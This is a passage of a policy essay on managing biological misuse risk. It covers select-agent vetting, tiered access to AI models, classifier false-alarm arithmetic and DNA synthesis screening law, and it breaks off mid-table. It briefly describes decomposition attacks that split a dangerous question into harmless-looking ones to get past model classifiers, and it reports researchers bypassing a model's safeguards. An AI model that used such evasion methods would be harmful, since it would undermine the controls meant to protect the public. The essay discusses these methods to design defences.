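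A laboratory that wants to work with a select agent must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture. The list of select agents has included human pathogens and a mildew that attacks maize. The laboratory states which agents it will hold, where and why, and names an official responsible for compliance. Everyone who will have access sends fingerprints to the FBI, which searches its records for anything that legally disqualifies them, such as a serious criminal conviction, unlawful drug use or, for most foreigners, citizenship of a state that sponsors terrorism. Approval lasts up to three years. Inspectors visit, sometimes without warning, and the laboratory must report any theft, loss or release.

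The FBI check covers facts on record and does not assess a person's state of mind. In 2012 the government therefore created a stricter top tier for agents such as anthrax, Ebola virus and smallpox. Laboratories that hold these agents must judge whether each person is suitable before giving them access, monitor them for worrying changes, and add physical barriers.

The evidence that all this improves security is thin. CDC staff reviewed 727 reports of possible theft, loss or release between 2004 and 2010. They confirmed no thefts, one loss and 11 infections of laboratory workers. But an inventory check can miss a theft, because a thief can take a speck of bacteria from a vial and grow more elsewhere. Known thefts were also rare before 2002, so there is little to compare. Registration did not stop an army laboratory at Dugway, Utah, from sending out live anthrax that its staff believed was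 dead. This went on for about a decade before it was discovered in 2015.

The evidence on cost is better. M. Beatrice Dias and colleagues (2010) studied papers on anthrax and Ebola virus from before and after the new laws. The numbers of papers and authors grew, and research did not become concentrated in a few large institutions. But each paper cost roughly two to five times as much research money as before, and authors entered and left the field faster than those studying an unregulated bacterium. The rules probably account for only part of the extra cost, because funding rose sharply after 2001 and some of it paid for buildings and new teams that had yet to publish.

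### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Twenty-two people fell ill, and five of them died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. Ivins died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors could bring charges, and the government closed the case in 2010.

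If the FBI was right that Ivins was the attacker, then an attacker had everything that a vetting scheme looks for. Ivins had a security clearance, a respected employer, decades of relevant experience and a project that required anthrax. He kept working with dangerous pathogens for several years after the 2002 law introduced FBI checks. A panel that read his psychiatric records reported in 2011 that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him from holding a clearance, and that the army could have discovered it by following up what it already knew.

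The attribution remains in doubt. Genetic tests linked the spores to a flask in Ivins's care, but other people had access to it. A National Academies committee found in 2011 that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the source but could not prove that it was. GAO, the congressional auditor, criticised how the FBI validated its tests and the lack of a full statistical analysis. No court heard the evidence. Even so, the spores belonged to a strain that few laboratories held, so if Ivins was innocent, the attacker may well have been another insider or someone with an insider's help.

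Closer scrutiny of staff might not solve the problem. In 2009 NSABB, the government's biosecurity advisory board, considered a national programme of psychological and other reliability checks. It concluded that the evidence that such checks would identify a dangerous insider was too weak to justify the burden on laboratories. The government later required suitability assessments for staff with access to the top tier of pathogens and toxins.

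### How tiered access to AI works

A laboratory can lock one freezer and leave the others open. A model's harmless and dangerous knowledge sits in the same parameters, so a developer has to control the answers instead. Suppose an agronomist at a national research institute wants to know why a fungus has begun to kill a resistant variety of maize. Tiered access would work roughly like this:

1. The developer verifies the person and the institution. It might check an identity document, confirm with the institute that the agronomist works there, and ask what the research is for.
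2. A safeguard classifier, a separate model that reads questions or answers, puts the question into a category. Anyone may ask which varieties resist the fungus, but a question about how the fungus overcomes resistance might need a verified account.
3. The system compares the category with the agronomist's level of access, then answers, refuses or escalates the question to a person or a slower check.
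4. The system logs the question and the outcome, so that investigators can look for patterns across many questions.
5. The developer withdraws access if the agronomist breaks the rules or leaves the institute, or if somebody steals the account.

If $a$ is the user's level of access and $c$ the level that the question requires, the basic rule is to answer when

$$a \ge c$$

The identity check sets $a$ and the classifier sets $c$, so an error in either can let a saboteur through or shut an honest scientist out.

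When a system blocks a question, it can still offer the user an answer from a less capable model. Anthropic's Fable 5 does this by sending questions blocked by its biology classifier to Opus 5. At launch, the classifier blocked almost all biology questions. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained it on more detailed rules, which cut these diversions by about 85% in the company's own tests. The change mostly helped people with everyday questions about health or school biology.

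The classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, because legitimate work in these fields can look just like an attack. Vaccine makers sometimes have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and researchers developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Even a better classifier can't fully separate legitimate requests from misuse if the words are the same, so the developer needs to know something about the user.

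Developers can respond to suspected misuse in several ways. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), for example, allows the company to warn users, slow or limit their use, or suspend or end their access.

### Matching questions to credentials

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) describes how a developer might vary the proof it requires from users according to what they ask. In an example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to all, laboratory methods for editing genes require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. Commercial services can check an identity for less than $2 per user. An identity check leaves a record that investigators can follow and may deter some people, but it doesn't show that the user is trustworthy.

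The proposal to require credentials for whole categories of questions is a response to decomposition attacks, in which a person splits a dangerous question into ordinary ones. A saboteur who asked how to defeat a maize variety's resistance might be refused, then ask ten questions that a plant science student could ask, each of which would look acceptable alone. If the system required credentials for that whole category, the saboteur would need a credential as well as clever wording.

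A developer could require verification only for questions that it would otherwise refuse. Honest users could then get more answers and nobody would lose access to any, though the checks would have to be strict enough to keep attackers out. Stopping decomposition attacks would burden users more, because they would need credentials to get answers that are now open to everyone.

Wybitul estimates from usage data for Anthropic's models that even a very crude rule, requiring verification for every question related to pathogens, would affect only 0.85% of queries. But 0.85% of a billion queries is 8.5 million, and most would come from biologists, doctors and students who need the answers. The percentage understates the burden on this group because it averages across all users, including those who never ask about pathogens.

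The classification could also go wrong, because a classifier smaller than the main model may miss something the main model understands. As a deeper solution, Wybitul suggests confining specialist knowledge to separate modules of a network. A module would switch on only when a question needed it, and the system would check the user's credentials at that moment. An attacker who kept the virology module switched off to avoid the check would also lose access to the virology knowledge. Nobody has yet shown that this works, and some dangerous knowledge may be impossible to separate from knowledge that harmless work depends on.

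### NTI's framework for biological tools

Many developers of specialised biological models let people download them. Carter and Butchello (2026) therefore link the checks on a user to both how dangerous the tool is and whether the user gets a copy or only sends requests to it online. They developed *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, through interviews with developers, funders and other experts, and a workshop in September 2025.

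| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may have a full copy | Who may use it online |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | A general model of proteins or genomes that nobody has validated in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a common gene therapy virus that evade immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
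| 4, high | Learned from the genomes of high-risk pathogens, and validated with new experiments on what their variants do | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

To count as an identifiable, legitimate user, the agronomist would need a working email address and a link to a suitable institution. To show a reason, they would need to join a video call or provide an identity document, and give some sign of belonging to the scientific community, such as publications. To show a specific project, they would send grant documents or proof of the institute's support, and the developer might contact a colleague who knew the plans.

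A tool offered online generally moves down one level because the host can screen requests and notice odd behaviour, such as a sudden burst of queries, whereas somebody with a full copy can remove the safeguards and pass the copy on. More people can also use a tool online, since they don't need powerful computers or the skill to run the model. Licences for tools at levels 3 and 4 would forbid sharing.

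Even at level 4, these checks are lighter than those for select agents, which include a criminal records search. They are also lighter than those of companies that make DNA, which often want a biosafety officer's signature before they fill a high-risk order. Carter and Butchello point out that a purely computational tool supplies no physical material. Their checks would probably deter an impostor, but Ivins would have had the publications, the project, the institution and the colleague to vouch for it.

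The levels are hard to assign. Carter and Butchello say that a full assessment needs experts on weapons and on the people who might use them, and that most developers don't have such experts. They instead offer a list of misuse scenarios and warning signs, such as whether a tool learned from new experimental data or works across many organisms. Two developers could use this list and reach different levels for the same tool, and each would have a reason to prefer the lower one.

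Scientists may also have little to gain from restricting access. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by an academic at the University of Virginia who serves on promotion committees, argues that these committees reward papers, open code and downloadable models. It took years to persuade them to value open software, and most would give little credit for a carefully restricted release. Somebody would also have to pay to keep an online service running after the grant ended. The framework asks funders to provide free or cheap hosting, which would help with the cost but wouldn't help scientists get promoted.

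### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI has two routes for biologists who need more help than its public models provide. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers the company's mainline models. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and describe research that fits their institution's mission. GPT-Rosalind, a more capable model made for life science research, has a separate route.

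OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) requires organisations to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict access to approved users in a secure setting. When GPT‑Rosalind launched in April 2026, only qualified business customers in the United States could apply. In September, OpenAI opened it to eligible organisations worldwide. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, these organisations need an Enterprise or Business agreement with OpenAI, while academic laboratories at American universities can apply through a separate plan.

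The terms for the mainline models are rather like a private version of the select agent rules. OpenAI asks customers to declare that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insiders and a named person who watches for insider threats. The controls might include regular reviews of who has access, and background checks where appropriate. Customers must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund at its sole discretion, and customers who break the terms must cover any resulting third-party claims against the company.

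These terms leave much of the vetting of individuals to the customer. The FBI checks each scientist who wants access to anthrax, whereas an AI company may know an organisation well but know little about many of the people with logins there. This arrangement is cheaper, and an employer is better placed than OpenAI to notice that an employee is behaving strangely. But the protection then depends on how well the employer checks its staff.

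OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced a further route for defenders, which gives free access to GPT-Rosalind to trusted teams building defences such as outbreak models, early detection and screening. The programme launched in May 2026 and takes qualified applicants from any country. Its first participants include Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which develops software to screen DNA orders. OpenAI also gave access to the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and to CEPI, a coalition that develops vaccines against epidemics.

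OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) limits approval for this defensive work. It excludes help with dangerous gain-of-function research, as the US government defines it, and says OpenAI can narrow or revoke access as circumstances change. OpenAI's rule therefore depends on a government definition that scientists already find unclear, so a team testing a new drug against resistant tuberculosis might not know whether its questions were allowed.

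OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* tells applicants to describe their team, project, budget and security. OpenAI reviews proposals as they arrive and gives no detailed feedback to those it rejects, though they can revise and resubmit. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the ordinary safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". None of these announcements gives the number of applicants, the share rejected or the time a decision takes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of that friction the programmes remove.

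### Anthropic and Google

According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable is open to the public, with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas, and Mythos is for vetted organisations. Life scientists can apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program for access to Mythos and other Claude models with safeguards that permit more biology. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a separate three-tier programme for security specialists.

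In *Expanding support for scientists* (August 2026), Anthropic announced 10,000 free or discounted places but said that researchers in biology and chemistry would still be limited to its less capable Opus models. It was setting up the access programme for life scientists with the US government and had enrolled the first participants, but did not say how many. Like OpenAI, it has given no figures for refusals or waiting times in these announcements.

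Google DeepMind gives people different levels of access to AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins, depending on how they will use it. Carter and Butchello report that anyone can use a version online, while people who show an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the parameters. This arrangement matches level 2 of Carter and Butchello's framework. But companies also restrict tools to protect their business, and those restrictions won't always apply to the most dangerous users. A small drug company may be no more dangerous than a university but have less access.

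### The false-alarm problem

Classifiers need identity checks partly because malicious users are so rare. Suppose that a model has 1,000,000 users and that 20 of them are malicious. A classifier flags 95% of the malicious users, which is 19 people, and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, which is about 5,000. The chance that a flagged user is malicious is then

$$\frac{19}{19 + 5{,}000} \approx 0.4\%$$

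If the developer blocks everyone flagged, it shuts out about 263 honest people for each malicious one. If an analyst spends ten minutes on each case instead, the work takes more than 800 hours. The analyst will also find nothing wrong in almost every case, which makes it easy to approve the next one without checking it carefully.

Many false alarms will come from biologists, since their honest questions look most like dangerous ones. Suppose 80% of the false alarms come from verified researchers, and the developer exempts those researchers from the classifier. About 1,000 false alarms remain. If none of the malicious users is verified, the classifier still flags 19 of them, and the share of flags that are correct rises to almost 2%. The analyst's work falls to about 170 hours.

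Now suppose that one of the 20 is a verified researcher. The classifier never examines that person's questions. If $M$ is the number of malicious users, $v$ the number of them who are verified and $d$ the share that the classifier detects, the expected number who get through is

$$v + (1-d)(M-v) = 1 + 0.05 \times 19 = 1.95$$

| | Honest users flagged | Malicious users flagged | Malicious users missed |
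|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone screened | 5,000 | 19 | 1 |
| Verified users exempt, none malicious | 1,000 | 19 | 1 |
| Verified users exempt, one malicious | 1,000 | About 18 | About 2 |

Verifying one malicious user has roughly doubled the number of malicious users who get an answer. The harm may more than double, because that user probably has a laboratory and the training to use it. If that user were ten times as likely to succeed as each of the others, the expected harm would be about seven and a half times what it would be if the developer screened everyone.

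Whether the exemption is worthwhile depends on what the answers could do. Let $b$ be the cost of wrongly blocking one honest researcher, $H$ the expected harm when a malicious one gets through, and $q$ the chance that there is a malicious one among those verified. The exemption spares 4,000 people, so it is worthwhile when

$$4{,}000\,b > 0.95\,qH$$

If $q$ is 10%, this holds as long as $H$ is less than about 42,000 times $b$. Many questions about toxicology or crop disease would meet this condition, but a question whose answer might help start a pandemic would not, because the possible harm is too large.

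A developer can therefore exempt verified users from some checks and keep others. If a second, narrower classifier screened verified users' requests only for the most dangerous content and detected 80% of the malicious users, the expected number who got through would fall from 1.95 to 1.15. In 2025 Anthropic described giving some users access to models without its classifiers' restrictions, after manually checking their organisation's legitimacy, their compliance with its policies and their information security. Its newer life science programme keeps some safeguards, though looser than the public ones, and keeping some is the better design for the most dangerous questions.

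### Small laboratories and poorer countries

Vetting favours people who are already well connected. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that measures of legitimacy are often biased against new or poorly funded organisations, particularly in the Global South. An agronomist at a small seed cooperative may have no institutional email address, publications or biosafety officer, yet may work with the farmers who most need the advice. Some of the experts they interviewed wanted flexible criteria and a human to judge unusual cases.

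Like classifiers, vetting can reject far more honest users than malicious ones. Suppose 20,000 researchers apply for access and one is malicious. If vetting wrongly rejects 5% of honest applicants and has a 50% chance of catching the malicious one, it turns away about 1,000 honest people for an even chance of stopping one saboteur. Vetting may also deter impostors from applying, which would improve this ratio, but nobody knows how many it deters.

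OpenAI's separate academic plan for GPT-Rosalind serves only laboratories at American universities. Free places in the biodefence programme may help some scientists elsewhere, but not an agronomist whose work has nothing to do with biodefence. Wybitul suggests that developers work with regional authorities and review applicants by hand where the usual certificates don't exist. This would require staff who know the institutions of many countries, and would make decisions slower and less consistent.

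### Privacy and stolen accounts

To trace misuse, an access scheme has to link questions to the real people who ask them. A scientist's questions may reveal an unpublished idea, and a company's may reveal its next product. Mythos models come with 30 days of data retention by default for safety monitoring. Anthropic is developing an alternative that would store the data on the customer's own systems and check it there automatically. Wybitul recommends clear privacy policies and methods of analysis that protect individual users. But hiding who asked what also makes it harder for an investigator to find a malicious insider.

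A thief can take over a verified account without passing any of the checks. If 20,000 verified accounts each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{20{,}000} \approx 86\%$$

Most thieves would want money or free computing rather than help making a crop disease, so this isn't the chance of an attack. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets for leaked login details, and OpenAI relies partly on customers to report a theft within a day. A day may be too long if the thief needs only a few answers. Physical security keys would make theft harder, and the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels would require them for some datasets. Checking a user's identity again before the most sensitive questions would also help.

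### Who decides who is legitimate

In the select agent programme, the law sets the grounds for refusal, and people the government turns down can ask for a review. OpenAI and Anthropic write their own criteria. A company might favour its large customers, refuse a critic or change its mind after bad press, and the applicant might never learn why. But companies know their models best and can change the rules within days, which matters when a new model appears every few months.

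Government control also has dangers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government's concerns followed a report that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that the company cut off everyone, because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time. The order therefore shut out Americans too, although the order itself would not have stopped a malicious American from using the models. When Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5, it began with a set of government-approved US organisations.

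Governments could leave the daily decisions to developers but set minimum terms. Applicants could have a right to be told the reasons for a decision, as long as these did not explain how to evade the checks, and to appeal to somebody outside the company. Developers could report how many people they accepted and refused in each country, and how long the decisions took. Under NTI's framework, platforms that host biological tools should use "transparent, defensible, and consistently applied criteria", and outsiders would need these figures to tell whether a company had met that standard.

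## Adding controls outside the model

A saboteur who gets past every check on a model still can't cause biological harm with an answer alone. The saboteur also needs a live pathogen or the DNA to make one, suitable equipment, and the skill to do work that about 95% of the novices in the eight-week laboratory trial failed at. The people who sell the materials, build the machines and run the laboratories can refuse to help.

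Suppose an attempt succeeds only if someone has a workable plan, obtains the materials and carries out the work correctly. If these steps are independent, the chance of success is

$$P = p_{\text{plan}} \times p_{\text{materials}} \times p_{\text{skill}}$$

Suppose a model raises the chance of a workable plan from 10% to 40%, while new checks by suppliers cut the chance of obtaining the materials from 50% to 10%. If the chance of doing the work correctly stays at 5%, $P$ falls from 0.25% to 0.2%. The checks more than offset the uplift, and suppliers don't need to know anything about the model to carry them out. They would work equally well for an open-weight model that its developer can no longer withdraw. But a model may also help with the later steps, for example by explaining why an experiment failed, which would raise $p_{\text{skill}}$ too.

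Some of these steps are easier to control than others. Lack of skill is a barrier that nobody controls, and it weakens as models give better advice. Much laboratory equipment is too common to restrict. Controlling synthetic DNA is more promising, because customers have to tell the supplier exactly which sequence they want. Carter's *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices* reports that nearly all synthetic DNA has come from central suppliers. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) call synthesis the key chokepoint for stopping misuse. They cite a review of more than 200 other physical chokepoints by Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds work on screening.

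### Two decades of voluntary screening

DNA companies make DNA with whatever sequence a customer requests. In 2002, researchers in New York State used commercially available DNA to build a working poliovirus without starting from a live virus. One of them said the work was a warning about terrorism, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Some companies had begun checking orders for dangerous sequences, a practice now called synthesis screening.

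In 2006 a Guardian reporter showed how patchy the checks were. The reporter used an invented company name to order a 78-nucleotide piece of the smallpox genome, which has about 185,000 nucleotides, and had it sent to a house in London. Scientists had helped design the order to minimize the danger.

DNA companies formed groups to agree on common methods, but screening costs money and the price of DNA was falling. In 2009 two large companies proposed an automatic check against a list of worrying sequences, which they would keep up to date. It was faster and cheaper than having experts examine doubtful matches, but less thorough, and the companies withdrew it after criticism. That November they helped found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agreed to have an expert review possible matches.

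In 2010 the government followed with guidance, also voluntary, that suppliers should screen double-stranded DNA for dangerous sequences as short as 200 base pairs. Epstein and colleagues cite a 2015 report of widespread compliance, but Mehta and Hopkins report that smaller suppliers were still inconsistent in 2024.

Uneven screening allows a refused customer to try elsewhere. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a roadmap from an American think tank, aims for more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers. Suppose that 80% of suppliers would stop a dangerous order. Somebody who tried three of them at random would have about an even chance of finding one that filled it:

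$$1 - 0.8^3 \approx 49\%$$

The same person would have more than a 99% chance of at least one refusal, since $1 - 0.2^3 = 0.992$. Refusals alone therefore give weak protection, but reporting them quickly to the police could give much more. Under a voluntary system, a company has to choose to report its own customer, which Epstein and colleagues say is difficult because customers also trust suppliers to protect their unpublished research.

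### From the 2024 framework to NSTM-6

The Biden administration tried to make screening compulsory through research funding. About three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA receive federal money, according to an estimate in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, so a rule for grant holders would affect most of the market. The White House science office's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (OSTP, 2024) told funding agencies to make grant holders buy only from suppliers that screened.

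The framework had two stages, described in *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. The first, due to begin on 26 April 2025, required suppliers to screen sequences of 200 nucleotides or more. The second, planned for October 2026, would have lowered the threshold to 50 and made suppliers look for short sequences that someone could join into a dangerous one. On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

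The replacement took 18 months: the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6) on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* and CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explain the new rules.

Suppose a plant scientist with a federal grant orders a 900-nucleotide gene from the fungus that is killing maize. The scientist must buy it from an "Adherent Supplier" on a public list that the health department, HHS, keeps in coordination with the Department of Agriculture. Because the order is at least 50 nucleotides long, the supplier must send it to a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The screener checks the order for "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. NIST maintains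 the list of these sequences and the algorithm for identifying them.

The supplier must also verify the scientist's identity. If the order is flagged, the screener reports it directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier reports any concern it can't resolve. Records must be kept for at least eight years. The earlier guidance used the same period because prosecutors have eight years to bring charges under a law against possessing biological agents without a peaceful purpose.

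Screening shorter DNA sequences leaves fewer pieces unchecked but raises more false alarms, because harmless organisms share many short stretches of DNA with dangerous relatives. Fifty nucleotides can code for at most 16 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, while 200 can code for 66, so a match at 50 is weaker evidence of what the DNA does. Most people who answered a government consultation in 2020 nevertheless favoured a threshold of 40 to 50 nucleotides.

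NSTM-6 also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. The supplier never sees what the machine makes, so the machine must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. The policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

The penalties resemble those in the July 2026 research policy, including the loss of federal funding for up to five years and claims under the False Claims Act. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The requirements take effect in phases and will apply in full from October 2027.

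### What NSTM-6 leaves out

The policy doesn't cover companies, laboratories or individuals who take no federal money. These private buyers account for an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens. A supplier that sells to both federally funded and private customers may find it simpler to screen everybody, but no rule requires this. A supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and can undercut rivals that do.

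The 25% understates how much this gap matters for misuse, because a saboteur, unlike an honest scientist, has a reason to prefer a supplier that doesn't screen. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in Science, says that the biologist Kevin Esvelt hopes the policy will push suppliers to screen all their customers anyway. Esvelt also worries about orders shorter than 50 nucleotides. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) share this concern in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for Sentinel Bio, and say that new ways of assembling genomes have made gene-length screening insufficient by itself.

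NIST has less than a year to write the standards and verify the screeners, but its duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, said the move from voluntary to verified screening was real progress but doubted that the money would arrive. If NIST has verified too few screeners by October 2027, the government will have to delay the rule or let a few companies handle every order.

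Synthesizers already in laboratories are another gap. Gigi Gronvall, the biosecurity expert who criticised July's research policy, points out that the new controls apply only to newly sold machines. NSTM-6 encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy machines back, but doesn't require them to. Monrad and colleagues know of nobody who works full-time on making these machines secure.

Screening also has to recognise dangerous sequences. A list of known pathogens may miss a protein that AI has redesigned, as Microsoft's Paraphrase Project showed. Mehta and Hopkins therefore want standards based on what a screening tool can detect, instead of a fixed list. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes another approach, Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio. Google DeepMind has shown that it can put a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without spoiling their function. The mark could help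 a supplier trace a design to its source, but a saboteur could use a model that adds no mark.

Not every pathogen comes from synthetic DNA, either. Gronvall notes that biologists have many other ways to alter DNA, and a fungus that already grows in farmers' fields needs no synthesis. Sentinel Bio is starting a programme on further points of control, including contract laboratories, automated laboratories, live pathogens and plasmids, the small rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes. Contract laboratories matter because a customer can pay for skill instead of learning it. This makes $p_{\text{skill}}$ less of a barrier, but it also means somebody else sees the experiment and can refuse to do it.

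### The American bills and rules elsewhere

Congress could extend screening to private buyers. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in January 2026. It would require screening by every supplier that sells to American customers, according to *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, a Washington Examiner opinion article supporting the bill. The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197.

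NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills. The combined law would cover resellers and makers of benchtop machines as well as DNA suppliers. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue binding rules and would then review them every two years. NTI hopes Congress will pass this law early in its next term, which begins in January 2027. The current bills lapse when the present term ends, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, and binding rules could easily be delayed until 2028.

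Support for such a law is unusually broad. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) is an open letter from life scientists, technologists and former White House officials. Its backers include OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. AI companies have an obvious reason to favour controls that DNA suppliers would pay for. Large DNA suppliers also support a legal requirement, which is more striking, though they may gain from it too. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, so badly designed rules could protect them from competition.

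The UK published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers and customers in October 2024. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU to screen, whoever the customer is. Member states would enforce it, with penalties of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. NSTM-6, S. 3741 and the EU proposal all provide for audits or tests of how well screening works.

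A national rule can affect suppliers abroad. American customers buy roughly 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, so foreign suppliers have a strong reason to meet American standards. China has no national screening policy, but large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined the international consortium and say they screen. A supplier that sells only within a country without screening rules has no such incentive.

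### Accidents by well-meaning users

Screening customers does little to prevent accidents, because an honest scientist should pass the check. An agronomist who passes can still let spores escape by testing a fungicide on the maize fungus in a shed with unfiltered vents.

GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that policymakers have focused too much on deliberate misuse. AI lets more people and organizations attempt advanced biology, including hobbyists, poorly funded laboratories and companies new to the field. GovAI calls them "gray zone" actors if their intentions are harmless or unclear and they handle dangerous materials outside, or at the margins of, the usual safety rules.

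The number of accidents depends on who does the extra work as well as how much they do. Suppose established laboratories carry out 1,000 risky experiments a year and have an accident in 0.1% of them, or one a year. If AI then enables newcomers to carry out another 500 a year, with an accident rate of 0.4%, they add two accidents, which triples the total while the number of experiments rises by half.

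GovAI gives priority to four measures:

- Developers would require a biosafety certificate or similar assurance before giving anyone access to models with high-risk biological abilities.
- A central registry would collect reports of accidents and near misses in work that involved AI.
- Insurers, funders and investors would check a laboratory's safety standards before backing it.
- Automated laboratories would follow physical containment standards, with set conditions for stopping an experiment until somebody reviews it.

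The registry would provide missing evidence on how many newcomers use AI for risky experiments and how often they have accidents. For now, the argument rests partly on a forecast. Since so few novices succeeded in the eight-week trial, the greater worry is probably people with some training, who can make an experiment work but have never had to contain it.

Certificates would add to the burden on small laboratories, which already struggle to prove that they are legitimate. Certificates would be easier to justify if developers or governments paid for the training. Unlike an identity check, a course on containment would teach an agronomist something useful about working safely.

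Some biosafety measures also hinder saboteurs. Good records of who uses a pathogen help a laboratory notice that some is missing, and routine inspections can reveal unapproved work. GovAI still calls biosafety a foundation for measures against deliberate attacks, not a substitute for them, because accidents are more frequent but usually less harmful than attacks.

### Limiting the damage from any source

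Vaccines, early detection and well-prepared hospitals limit the harm from an outbreak whether it begins with an attack, an accident or an animal market. Gronvall calls DNA screening necessary but only one of many methods, and wants more money for preparedness.

Suppose that each year a dangerous outbreak has a 2% chance of arising naturally, a 0.5% chance of starting with an accident and a 0.5% chance of starting with an attack, and that all three would be equally harmful. Screening that prevented half the attacks would cut the expected harm by about 8%:

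$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5\%}{2\% + 0.5\% + 0.5\%} \approx 8\%$$

Preparedness that reduced the harm of every outbreak, natural or deliberate, by a quarter would reduce total harm by the same share. Screening would prevent more of the total harm if attacks were much worse than natural outbreaks, as they might be if somebody designed a pathogen to resist existing vaccines. Preparedness based on those vaccines would then achieve less.

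*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats prevention as one part of a wider defence that includes detecting an outbreak, tracing its source, responding and recovering. Preparedness might also discourage attacks, because an attacker can expect to achieve less against a country that can contain the damage. But much of this defence doesn't yet exist. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) describes the US system as structurally incapable of detecting and responding to some kinds of threat.

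### When the answer is the weapon

Cybersecurity has no equivalent of the DNA supplier. If a model finds a flaw in a widely used program and writes code that exploits it, the user can run the code straight away. The user needs no materials, and the answer supplies much of the skill. The main thing the user still needs is a target whose owner hasn't fixed the flaw.

The best opportunity to intervene therefore belongs to the people who maintain and run the software. Developers try to give them a head start by letting selected defenders use a powerful model before everyone else, a form of trusted access. If the defenders find $N$ flaws that attackers with a similar model would also find, and they repair a share $F(T)$ of them during a head start of length $T$, the number still open when the attackers catch up is

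$$N \times \bigl(1 - F(T)\bigr)$$

A better model can find more flaws, but defenders benefit only if somebody repairs them. Suppose defenders get a model three months before attackers get a similar one, and use it to find 1,000 flaws. If they repair 90% of the flaws in that time, attackers can exploit the remaining 100. If they repair only 10%, attackers can exploit 900.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives defenders early access to Anthropic's models so they can find software flaws. It has found flaws much faster than maintainers have fixed them. Many of the unfixed flaws would be hard for attackers to exploit or not worth the trouble, but a long backlog gives them more to choose from.

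A programmer who can repair one flaw in days may need years to repair hundreds, and volunteers maintain many important programs. Each repair also needs testing, because a hasty change can break the software. Users aren't protected until they install the repair.

More money for maintainers would probably help more than sending them another thousand reports. Developers could also include a tested repair with each report and start with the flaws that would do the most damage. If repairs still fell behind, a developer could delay wider release of the model until maintainers had fixed the most serious flaws. The delay would work only until a rival released a similar model or somebody published the parameters of one.

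### Which uplift can be controlled downstream

Controls outside the model work best when a user must obtain something scarce from a person or company that can recognise the danger and has a duty to act. Different kinds of help meet this condition to very different degrees:

| What the model helps with | What the user still needs | Who can intervene | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
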